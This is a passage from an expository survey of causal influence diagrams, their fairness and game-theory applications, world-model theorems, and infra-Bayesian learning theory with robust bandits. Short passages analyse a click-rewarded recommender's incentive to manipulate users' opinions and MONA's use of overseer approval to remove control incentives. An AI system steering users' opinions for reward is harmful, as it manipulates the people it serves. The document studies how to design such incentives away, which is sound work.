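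Hiding applicants' schools from the model removes the response incentive on race, but it makes the predictions worse if schools really differ. It also gives race value of information, because the school no longer blocks the path from race to the grade. If somebody later gives the model applicants' race, or something closely correlated with it, an accurate model will use that information.

The same paper applies the instrumental control incentive to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks, so the graph has a path from the decision through the opinions to the utility. Emotional users may be easier to predict, which would give the system an incentive to recommend posts that provoke strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from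 the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions brings no reward. The fix fails if the separate model was trained on users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed.

A designer can use these results to rule out an incentive, but not to rank the incentives that remain. The results also require a correct causal graph, which is easier to draw than in most of social science when the designer chose the system's inputs and reward. But the arrow from race to high school is still an empirical claim about society.

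### When fair data produces unfair predictions

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues applied the diagrams to fairness most extensively in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022). They asked when a model would add a disparity absent from its training data, which is a different problem from the commonly cited one of biased data leading to biased models.

Let $A$ be a sensitive attribute with groups $a_0$ and $a_1$, $Y$ the actual outcome and $\hat Y$ the model's prediction. The gap between the groups in any quantity $V$ is

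$$\mathrm{ATV}(V) = E(V \mid A=a_1) - E(V \mid A=a_0),$$

and the *introduced total variation* is the amount by which the gap in predictions exceeds the gap in outcomes:

$$\mathrm{ITV} = |\mathrm{ATV}(\hat Y)| - |\mathrm{ATV}(Y)|.$$

The paper's first example is a hiring test. Among male applicants, 80% have a degree in maths and 20% in statistics, and among women the proportions are reversed. Maths graduates pass the test 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%. Men therefore pass 50.6% of the time and women 49.4%, a gap of 0.012. A model that uses only the degree and minimizes its squared error predicts 0.51 or 0.49, so the gap in predictions is also 0.012. But if the model must output "pass" or "fail" and minimizes its number of mistakes, it predicts that every maths graduate passes and every statistics graduate fails. It predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of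 0.6, so the introduced total variation is $0.6 - 0.012 = 0.588$.

Ashurst and colleagues drew the prediction as a decision node and the model's score as a utility node. They proved that a graph allows cases where every optimal model introduces a disparity if and only if some input is both useful for the prediction and statistically connected to the sensitive attribute. Most realistic hiring systems would meet that condition, so it rarely rules out an introduced disparity.

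The condition is stricter if the best prediction is always the expected outcome given the inputs, as it is with squared error. Introduced total variation is then possible only if the model can't observe the sensitive attribute and would benefit from observing it, which is the value-of-information test again. Giving the model the attribute therefore removes the problem. If $A$ is among the inputs, averaging the predictions within a group gives

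$$E(\hat Y \mid a) = E\bigl(E(Y \mid \text{inputs}) \mid a\bigr) = E(Y \mid a),$$

so the gap in predictions equals the gap in outcomes.

In one example, a music course has equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group has high aptitude. High-aptitude students pass the final test 95% of the time and low-aptitude students 5% of the time, so the outcomes are fair. The model's only input is the result of an initial test, which is biased against women. Every high-aptitude man passes it, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Low-aptitude students of either gender pass it 5% of the time. The best predictions under squared error are as follows.

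| Initial test | Student | Prediction without gender | Prediction with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | man | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Passed | woman | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Failed | man | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Failed | woman | 0.095 | 0.136 |

When the model isn't given gender as an input, its predictions average 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women. Adding gender brings both averages to 0.5, because the model can then adjust for the talented women whom the initial test wrongly failed. This counts against the common idea that withholding gender makes a model fairer.

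The remedy has drawbacks. Women who passed the initial test get slightly lower predictions than before and might reasonably object. The law may also forbid using gender. And if the university rounds the predictions to "pass" or "fail", the model repeats the result of the biased initial test whether or not it knows gender, and the gap is 0.05 either way. Accepting each student with a probability equal to the prediction would avoid this, but few applicants would want admission decided by lottery.

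Equalized odds, an established fairness standard, already prevents introduced total variation when the outcome is pass or fail. It requires men and women who will pass to have the same distribution of predictions, and likewise for men and women who will fail. The gap between men's and women's average predictions is then the gap in their pass rates multiplied by the difference between the average predictions for people who pass and people who fail. That difference is at most 1, so the gap in predictions can't exceed the gap in pass rates. The new measure is less demanding, since the hiring model that predicts 0.51 and 0.49 violates equalized odds but introduces no disparity.

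A single overall gap can also hide a problem. Suppose human reviewers give every applicant 5 points for either a maths or a statistics degree, then unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model trained on these scores is given only the degree. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, the best model gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The average gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, so introduced total variation is negative and the model looks like an improvement. But the reviewers considered the degrees equally good, and the model penalizes statistics because more women study it. An auditor who had approved the degree as a fair criterion would miss this. Ashurst and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, which compares gender's effect on the outcomes with its effect on the predictions along one chosen causal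 path. Along the path through the degree, the effect is 0 in the reviewers' scores and 0.72 in the model's predictions.

They generated random six-node graphs with random probabilities to see how often a disparity appears when a graph allows one. In 1,000 models that met the basic condition, introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% when the models minimized mistakes. In another 1,000 that met the stricter condition, it exceeded 0.01 in 16% when the best prediction was the expected outcome. Nobody knows how closely real admissions or hiring data resemble these random models, so the percentages mostly show that the effect can occur without carefully chosen probabilities.

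### Parallel work by fairness specialists

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), of Columbia University, give almost the same hiring example in *Mind the Gap*. Their imagined company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. If it used a model that predicted each applicant's chance of being hired and rounded it to yes or no, it would hire every man and no woman, widening the gap from two percentage points to 100. Plecko and Bareinboim cite neither Ashurst and colleagues nor any of Everitt's papers.

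For each type of causal path, their method divides the disparity into a part already present in the outcomes and a part that rounding adds. When they applied it to data from a Boston intensive care unit, they found that rounding added to a direct disadvantage for African-American patients in access to the most acute care. They also asked whether, under American discrimination law, an employer that a court allows to use a variable correlated with race because the business needs it may also use a rounding rule that magnifies the disparity. They proposed one legal standard that would forbid this and another that would allow it.

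*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), a proposal for legal audits, likewise compares the disparity in an algorithm's predictions with the disparity in past human decisions. It distinguishes algorithms that reproduce a disparity from those that amplify, reduce, reverse, remove or create one.

Specialists therefore cared about the problem, but no fairness researchers outside Everitt's circle are known to have used the theorems about incentives. In the other direction, Ashurst and colleagues took their measure of the gap between groups from a 2018 paper by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim. After Everitt's first preprint, Bareinboim's group also independently proved that the graphical test for value of information can't be improved.

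A developer can apply the graphical criteria before building anything, whereas Plecko and Bareinboim's approach requires data on real people and the model's scores for them. Checking a design that early should appeal to regulators, but they would usually need data anyway, because the basic condition is so easy to meet that the check would usually show only that a disparity is possible.

### Games between several agents

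*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) combined Koller and Milch's diagrams for several agents with Pearl's theory of causation. People change their strategies when the rules change. If a regulator caps one of an insurer's prices, the insurer may raise another, and its competitors may respond. An ordinary causal graph of the old market would not show these reactions.

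Hammond and colleagues added a node to these diagrams for each agent's decision rule and one for the probabilities that govern each variable. Arrows between these nodes show when a change in one would give an agent reason to revise its rule. One can then ask, for example, whether fixing a variable would raise a player's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. They also showed that their diagrams often reveal more self-contained smaller games than the usual game tree does, which helps to rule out threats that no rational player would carry out.

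Hammond and colleagues included a case study of insurance pricing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses informal causal chains when it weighs the costs and benefits of a proposed policy, and the case study offers a more formal treatment. It is a demonstration by the method's developers and doesn't show that the regulator adopted it. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) builds on their work. It moves from ordinary influence diagrams to diagrams for several agents and then to causal games, using an example in which an adversary also acts strategically.

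### What a successful agent reveals about its world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which came out of this line of work, shows that an agent that keeps succeeding after many changes to its environment must have learned what causes what there. In his survey for mathematicians, Levine uses a thermostat as a contrast. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it responds to a cold room by making the room colder. It succeeds only as long as its surroundings stay the same, so it doesn't need to track cause and effect.

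The proof recovers the agent's causal knowledge from the points at which it changes its mind. Here is a simplified version of an example that Levine gives. A disease has two forms, treatment A cures only the first form, and treatment B cures only the second. The agent can't see which form a patient has. Let $q$ be the natural frequency of the first form. Now suppose an experimenter gives patients the first form with probability $\alpha$, otherwise leaves them alone, and tells the agent what $\alpha$ is. Treatment A works with probability $\alpha + (1-\alpha)q$, so an agent that wants to cure people switches from B to A when

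$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)q = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the agent switches at $\alpha = 0.375$, then $q$ must be 0.2. An observer who knows only the agent's goal and switching point can therefore work out how common the first form is. The observer can recover more probabilities, and eventually the arrows of the causal graph, by mixing other pairs of interventions in the same way.

The general theorem applies to an agent that faces a large family of changes to individual variables, including changes that hide some of its observations. The agent's regret under each change is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of that of the best policy for the altered environment. If regret is zero under every change, the agent's behaviour determines the exact causal graph and joint probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. If regret is at most some small $\delta$, the recovered model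 is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to $\delta$. The theorem has exceptions for coincidences such as exact ties between options. It also assumes that the agent's decision affects its utility directly, without altering any of the other variables that utility depends on.

Levine stresses that the theorem doesn't show where, or even whether, the agent stores such a model. A lookup table with the right answer for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem. The observer must also know the agent's goal, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs.

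The follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an algorithm can estimate from its policy how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. For goals made of $n$ smaller goals in sequence, the error in each estimated probability shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the guarantee is five times tighter with 100 smaller goals than with 4. This holds even for agents that fail most of the time.

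In research on world models, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cite both papers. *A Unifying Perspective* also cites an extension to cases where the agent's decision alters the variables behind its score. These citations show interest beyond the study of incentives, but they don't establish that anyone's argument depends on the theorems.

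### How much credit the older diagrams deserve

Fairness was a planned use. The abstract of the 2019 paper gives the example of a classifier for job applications that should not use a candidate's ethnicity, and fairness is one of the paper's two worked applications. The fairness researcher Silvia Chiappa, a coauthor of Ashurst's paper, had already commented on the 2019 work. Everitt and colleagues also announced a sequel about several agents, so causal games were expected too. The theorem about world models is more likely to have been unplanned, because the founding paper was about what an agent would want to know or control, not what an observer could learn from watching it.

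The same small group did nearly all of this work. Everitt was an author of every paper described here on incentives, fairness, causal games and world models, except those by fairness specialists and those that only cite or apply the results. One Leverhulme Trust grant supported both the 2021 paper on incentives and Ashurst's paper on fairness.

The clearest uses of the diagrams by others are in AI safety, the field Everitt's group intended them for. *MONA* (2025) describes a way to train an agent to care only about its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each step. It uses the test for instrumental control incentives to prove that such an agent, unlike an ordinary one, has no incentive to control later states. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

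It is harder to say which results needed the new formalism. Ashurst and colleagues write that their results about gaps between groups could also be stated in ordinary Bayesian networks, without causal arrows. Half of their main proof uses a fact about useless observations that Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published in 1998. The other half does use the newer work, adapting a construction from the 2021 paper, although Plecko and Bareinboim reached the same basic point about rounding without it. The link between response incentives and counterfactual fairness does depend on the fully causal diagram. The theorem about world models uses the diagram to state the decision problem, but according to Levine, its proof uses none of the four incentive criteria.

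Later papers may draw influence diagrams with causal arrows without having been influenced by Everitt. Decision analysts have combined influence diagrams with causation since Heckerman and Shachter's work in the 1990s. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026), for instance, gives an algorithm for building such diagrams from a causal graph and a description of what someone values, and the algorithm could easily belong to that earlier tradition.

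Howard and his colleagues defined the value of information, Shachter defined the value of control in 1986, and Koller and Milch supplied the basis for causal games. Everitt and his coauthors added the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive, and proved that all four tests are as sharp as possible. The strongest candidate here for an idea that proved unexpectedly useful on a large scale is the older influence diagram, which decision analysts designed to help people choose and AI researchers later used to predict what machines would do.

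## Infra-Bayesian learning theory: learning when no hypothesis is fully right

A causal influence diagram gives correct answers only if its graph is right. Much of learning theory has a similar weakness, because its guarantees assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right.

A Bayesian learner can fail badly without it. Suppose the learner predicts coin tosses and considers only two hypotheses, that each toss lands heads with probability 0.7 and that each does so with probability 0.3. It starts with equal confidence in both. In fact the tosses alternate: heads, tails, heads, tails. After each head, the learner has seen one more head than tails, so it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and predicts another head with probability

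$$0.7\times 0.7 + 0.3\times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

The next toss is always tails, which makes the counts equal and puts the learner back where it started. It never improves, and anyone who noticed the pattern could win money from it on every second toss.

Adding the alternating pattern to the list of hypotheses would fix this case. But suppose the tosses come from an opponent who runs a copy of the learner's program and always produces the side that the learner considers less likely. The opponent's program does everything the learner's does and a little more, so the learner can't run it as one of its own hypotheses. (When two learners each need a hypothesis about the other, this becomes the grain of truth problem.)

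Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed an answer in August 2020, in a series of forum posts beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy had most of the ideas, and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, wrote them up. Like Demski and Garrabrant, they held that an AI can't fully describe a world it is part of, but they held that it could still learn some property of that world, such as "every second bit is 0", and act well using only that property.

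### Judging a hypothesis by its worst case

Kosoy and Appel therefore represent a hypothesis as a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" becomes the set of all distributions in which those bits are certain to be 0. The other bits may follow any pattern, and the learner assigns no probabilities to the patterns. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

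An agent with a credal set $\Psi$ values a reward $f$ at its lowest expected value over the set,

$$\underline{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu\in\Psi} E_\mu[f],$$

and chooses the action for which this value is highest. Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary adversary who picks the worst distribution Murphy.

Suppose a machine has two arms. Arm B succeeds half the time. Arm A's chance of success may change from one pull to the next, and is known only to stay between 0.4 and 0.9. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, and pulls B. A Bayesian has to choose a prior first. If the prior is uniform over the range, A's expected success rate is 0.65, so the Bayesian pulls A. Compared with pulling A, pulling B yields an average of 0.4 fewer successes per pull if A succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.1 more if A succeeds 40% of the time.

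The agent can still learn to act less cautiously, because it assumes the worst case only within a hypothesis and can learn which hypotheses to rely on. More than one hypothesis can be true. Suppose the agent also considers the narrower hypothesis that arm A's chance of success never falls below 0.7. If that is true, a good learner will eventually earn about 0.7 per pull or more, even though the range from 0.4 to 0.9 is also a correct description.

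### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

Worst-case reasoning causes problems when the agent learns something partway through a plan. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with two environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". In Copy, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

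Kosoy and Appel consider only plans that don't randomize. If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. If it also says "tails" after heads, it earns 0.5 on average in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.5. If it says "heads" after heads, it earns 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The plan with the best worst case is therefore to say "tails" however the coin lands.

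Now the coin lands heads. If the agent simply conditions each environment on this, "heads" earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

Kosoy and Appel repair this by replacing each probability distribution with a scaled measure and an offset. The pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$ consists of a distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda \ge 0$ and a number $b \ge 0$, and it gives the reward $f$ the value

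$$\lambda E_\mu[f] + b.$$

A set of such pairs that meets some further conditions is an infradistribution, and the agent again uses the lowest value in the set. Let $L$ be 1 for histories that fit a new observation and 0 for all others, and let $g$ be the reward under the agent's plan. The update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\bigr),$$

where $\mu(\cdot)$ means the expected value under $\mu$. The first part discards the histories that the observation rules out. The second adds to the offset whatever the agent would have expected to earn in them.

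In the example, each environment starts with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. After heads, the scale is 0.5 in both, because heads had probability 0.5. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have said "tails" and earned 1 in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse Heads. Multiplying these rewards by the probability of tails gives offsets of 0.5 and 0.25.

| Environment | Scale | Offset | Value of "heads" | Value of "tails" |
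|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reverse Heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The worst cases are the same as before the toss, so the agent still says "tails". The last step rescales the values so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Here that means subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5, which turns the two worst cases into 0 and 0.5 without changing their order.

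A drawback of this consistency is that the right action depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Suppose the agent had foolishly committed to saying "heads" if the coin landed tails. The offsets would be 0 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. "Heads" would then have a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads".

Kosoy and Appel also wanted to handle environments that respond to predictions of what the agent will do, which had been a difficulty in MIRI's work on decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one holding \$1. The opaque box holds \$10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Plain worst-case reasoning favours taking both, because that guarantees \$1, while the opaque box alone might be empty.

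The infra-Bayesian solution treats each possible prediction as a separate environment and adds an imaginary rule that an agent who acts against the prediction receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never picks an environment whose prediction is wrong. Taking one box is then worth \$10 and taking both is worth \$1. This simple version doesn't quite work in general, and the infinite reward makes some of the mathematics ugly. According to a later comment on the founding post, the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to a natural consequence of the mathematics.

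### What was already known

Credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi named them, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences.

Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), explains the appeal of the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People usually pay the same for a \$100 bet on red as for one on black, but they pay less for either bet on the second urn. No prior explains this, because a Bayesian's prices for red and black must add up to \$100 for each urn, so equal prices would both be \$50. If the credal set for the second urn allows any chance of red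 from 0.4 to 0.6, both bets on it are worth \$40 under the rule.

Engineers and operations researchers had also planned for the worst case in decisions that unfold over time. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, studied robust Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the probability of each next state after each action. A robust one specifies a set of possible probabilities instead, and the planner looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them.

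Kosoy and Appel added the offset, the update rule it makes possible, and a way to apply both to agents that act on their environment and learn from it. They did not originate the basic account of belief and choice.

### Robust bandits

A bandit problem is the simplest model of learning by acting. In each round, a learner pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. Kosoy's thesis introduced a version that uses credal sets. She called this version imprecise bandits and later renamed it robust bandits.

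The learner starts with a class of hypotheses $H$. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to every arm $x$, and one of them, $h^*$, is true. In round $t$ the learner pulls an arm $x_t$. An adversary then picks any distribution from $h^*(x_t)$, possibly a different one each time and possibly in response to everything the learner has done. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and receives a known reward $r(x_t,y_t)$. The best guarantee available to someone who knows $h$ is

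$$V_h = \max_x \min_{P\in h(x)} E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],$$

and the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Bigr].$$

This still assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true. The assumption is much weaker than ordinary realizability, because a hypothesis can be true without specifying most of the environment's behaviour.

In adversarial bandits, a standard model, the benchmark is instead the single arm that would have earned the most in hindsight. In the machine whose arm B has a success rate of 0.5, arm A's rate is known only to stay between 0.4 and 0.9. If A's rate is in fact 0.9 in every round, a learner that always pulls B has no regret in Kosoy's sense, because 0.5 per round is the best guarantee under that hypothesis, but it earns 0.4 less per round than the best arm in hindsight.

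Kosoy accepts the weaker benchmark because the stronger one, the best choice in hindsight, is often unattainable. With infinitely many arms, a learner can compete with the best arm in hindsight only if rewards vary in some regular way from arm to arm. For some robust decision processes, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Her main example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Two roads lead out of a residential district, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant, but the city doesn't know either. How residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light gets slightly longer,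 so rewards need not vary smoothly with the settings. The city can still learn the two averages and plan for the worst division of trips, in which everyone goes wherever the wait is longer.

### Three rounds of results

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and repeatedly pulls the arm that is best under that hypothesis. The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the adversary will do within it. If the guarantee holds, the learner loses little. Otherwise, the average outcome eventually rules out enough hypotheses to shrink the set substantially.

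She proved that regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, that is a total regret of 1,000 after a million rounds, or a thousandth of a unit per round. Her theorem covers hypotheses given by linear equations, such as "trips to the beach and the cinema add up to $\theta$ on average". She found that simple examples with inequalities often have poor bounds, though a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits avoids the problem when there are only a few arms.

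The constant in Kosoy's bound depends on the number of unknown parameters and on an angle. The angle matters because the equations confine the average outcome to a flat surface, such as a line through a disc. If the line only grazes the disc, a tiny error in its position greatly changes which outcomes are possible. Kosoy proved lower bounds showing that the angle matters for any algorithm. She also proved that regret can be kept to logarithmic growth when the best arm is ahead of the others by a clear margin. She did not address computing time.

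Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory from linear bandits to a much wider range of decisions. They started from the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure by Dylan Foster and colleagues of how hard a class of ordinary models is to learn. Let $\overline{M}$ be the learner's current prediction, $f^M(a)$ the expected reward of action $a$ under model $M$, and $D$ a distance between distributions. One version of the coefficient is

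$$\min_{p}\,\max_{M}\Bigl\{\max_a f^M(a) - E_{a\sim p}\bigl[f^M(a)\bigr]\;:\; E_{a\sim p}\bigl[D^2(\overline{M}(a),M(a))\bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\Bigr\}.$$

The learner draws its actions at random from a distribution $p$. For any model, these actions should either earn nearly as much as the best action or produce evidence that distinguishes the model from the prediction. The coefficient is the largest loss among models that the evidence would fail to distinguish from the prediction.

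Appel and Kosoy made the distance one-sided, because a credal set can produce anything that a smaller set inside it can. They also softened the cutoff, since the original algorithm gave no guarantee for models just outside it. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but together they show which classes allow regret to grow more slowly than $T$ raised to some power below 1, if the learner can make good enough predictions.

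For the predictions they built a market, an idea they credit partly to Garrabrant and colleagues' short paper on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds keep straying from everything it allows, its bettor keeps winning. Since no bettor can own more than all the wealth, the squared errors, added over all rounds, are at most

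$$\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. With 1,000 hypotheses and 99% confidence, the total is about 12, however many rounds there are.

The market also includes a pessimist, who bets on lower rewards to correct overly optimistic predictions. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm earns at least 0.7, the arm actually earns 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor makes nothing, but the pessimist profits until the prediction comes down. The design is recognizably a logical inductor's, although Appel and Kosoy borrowed the idea of a market and none of the theorems.

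For linear robust bandits, they reduced the dependence on the number of parameters from quadratic to linear. They also improved a bound for learning robust decision processes in episodes, which Yi Tian and colleagues had studied as a model of learning among several agents. Tian's bound grows as $T^{2/3}$ with the number of episodes $T$, and the new one grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Without the other factors, the bounds after a million episodes would be 10,000 and 1,000, but some of those factors are larger in the new bound.

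The proof replaces every robust process with a simpler one that uses a single inequality to constrain only one recommended action in each state. The simpler description is true whenever the original is, and a learner that does well against it also does well against the original. This step would make no sense with ordinary probabilistic models, which must describe the result of every action. The resulting algorithm is too slow for large problems, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a fast one exists.

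### A fast learner and its limits

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gave the first fast algorithm for a broad class of linear robust bandits. In this class, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm $x$ to the average outcome $y$. Under the true hypothesis, the vectors $(1,x,y)$ for all permitted pairs of $x$ and $y$ lie in a subspace that the learner doesn't know.

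If there were no noise, the learner could add a new direction of the subspace to those it already had after each surprising outcome. Because noise keeps any observation from establishing a direction for certain, Kosoy and Pathak's learner instead keeps an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball and stretches toward the combinations it has seen.

The simpler of their two algorithms works in blocks of $n$ rounds.

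1. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, pull that arm throughout the block. Otherwise, pull the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best.
2. Average the outcomes of the block.
3. If the average lies inside the ellipsoid, leave the ellipsoid alone. If it lies outside, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

A small ellipsoid contains few bad outcomes, so the learner's estimates are optimistic. When the average lies inside, the reward was about as good as expected, and the block costs at most about $\sqrt{n}$ in regret. When it lies outside, the block may cost as much as $n$. But each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so this happens only about $\log n$ times. Total regret is therefore about

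$$n\log n + \frac{T}{n}\sqrt{n},$$

which is smallest, apart from logarithms, when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, that means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of about 10,000. The learner never identifies directions that the adversary doesn't use, but it doesn't need to.

The better algorithm replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty that grows with distance. It recalculates the average after every round and can switch arms as soon as the evidence against its current estimate is strong enough, rather than at the end of a fixed block. A badly chosen arm may then last only a few rounds. Regret falls to about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 for a million rounds. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly themselves and that OpenAI's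 model GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved it to $\sqrt{T}$.

Choosing an arm means maximizing a minimum, which is often hard to compute. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum. This leaves a single quadratic problem with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, for which Daniel Bienstock published a polynomial-time method in 2016.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations contain products of the arm and the outcome. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still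 hard.

The fast algorithm doesn't cover the simplex, which is an awkward gap because the possible probabilities for a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. One such example in Kosoy's thesis is a patient who each month has some combination of three symptoms. NP-hardness is about how difficulty grows with problem size, so a case with only three symptoms may still be manageable by other means.

### The first implementation

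In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (May 2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. They implemented the 2020 update rule, including its offset, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds. The agent stores only the corner points of its set of scaled measures, which is enough because the update never creates new corners.

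Aryal and colleagues first checked that the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when its set contains a single measure. They then gave it two arms whose chances of success could change every round, the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, so its chance of success in any round is at most 0.3 lower than if it had pulled the first. For a Bayesian agent certain that the first arm is better, the gap can reach 0.5. But Aryal and colleagues chose that prior as an illustration, and they note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also favour the second arm.

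In Newcomb's problem with the payoffs above, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%. This is optimal because, at an accuracy of $\alpha$, one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and two boxes earn $11-10\alpha$, so one box earns more when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the test involved no learning.

The most informative experiment has two arms that succeed 70% and 30% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with one that may be wrong.

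| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling is a common method in which a Bayesian agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs. With the wrong prior, it did only slightly better, and its median regret was 595.2.

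The infra-Bayesian agent therefore did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and about a hundred times worse when most were safe. The comparison also leaves out a moderately cautious Bayesian, such as one with a 10% prior on risky worlds instead of the mistaken 1%. The reported regrets fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, which lowers the better arm's expected reward by 10 in a risky world. A Bayesian who knows which arm is better should avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above about 4%, because $0.7 - 10\times 0.04 = 0.3$, the other arm's expected reward.

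Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. They implemented the rule for updating beliefs but not the bandit algorithms with $\sqrt{T}$ regret guarantees, so their experiments don't test those guarantees.

### Planned results from a small group

Kosoy and Appel foresaw the work on bandits. Their founding post, whose central problem was learning without realizability, lists "unrealizable bandits" and game theory among the subjects of later posts. The market they borrowed from logical induction is a more surprising connection, but logical induction is also part of agent foundations.

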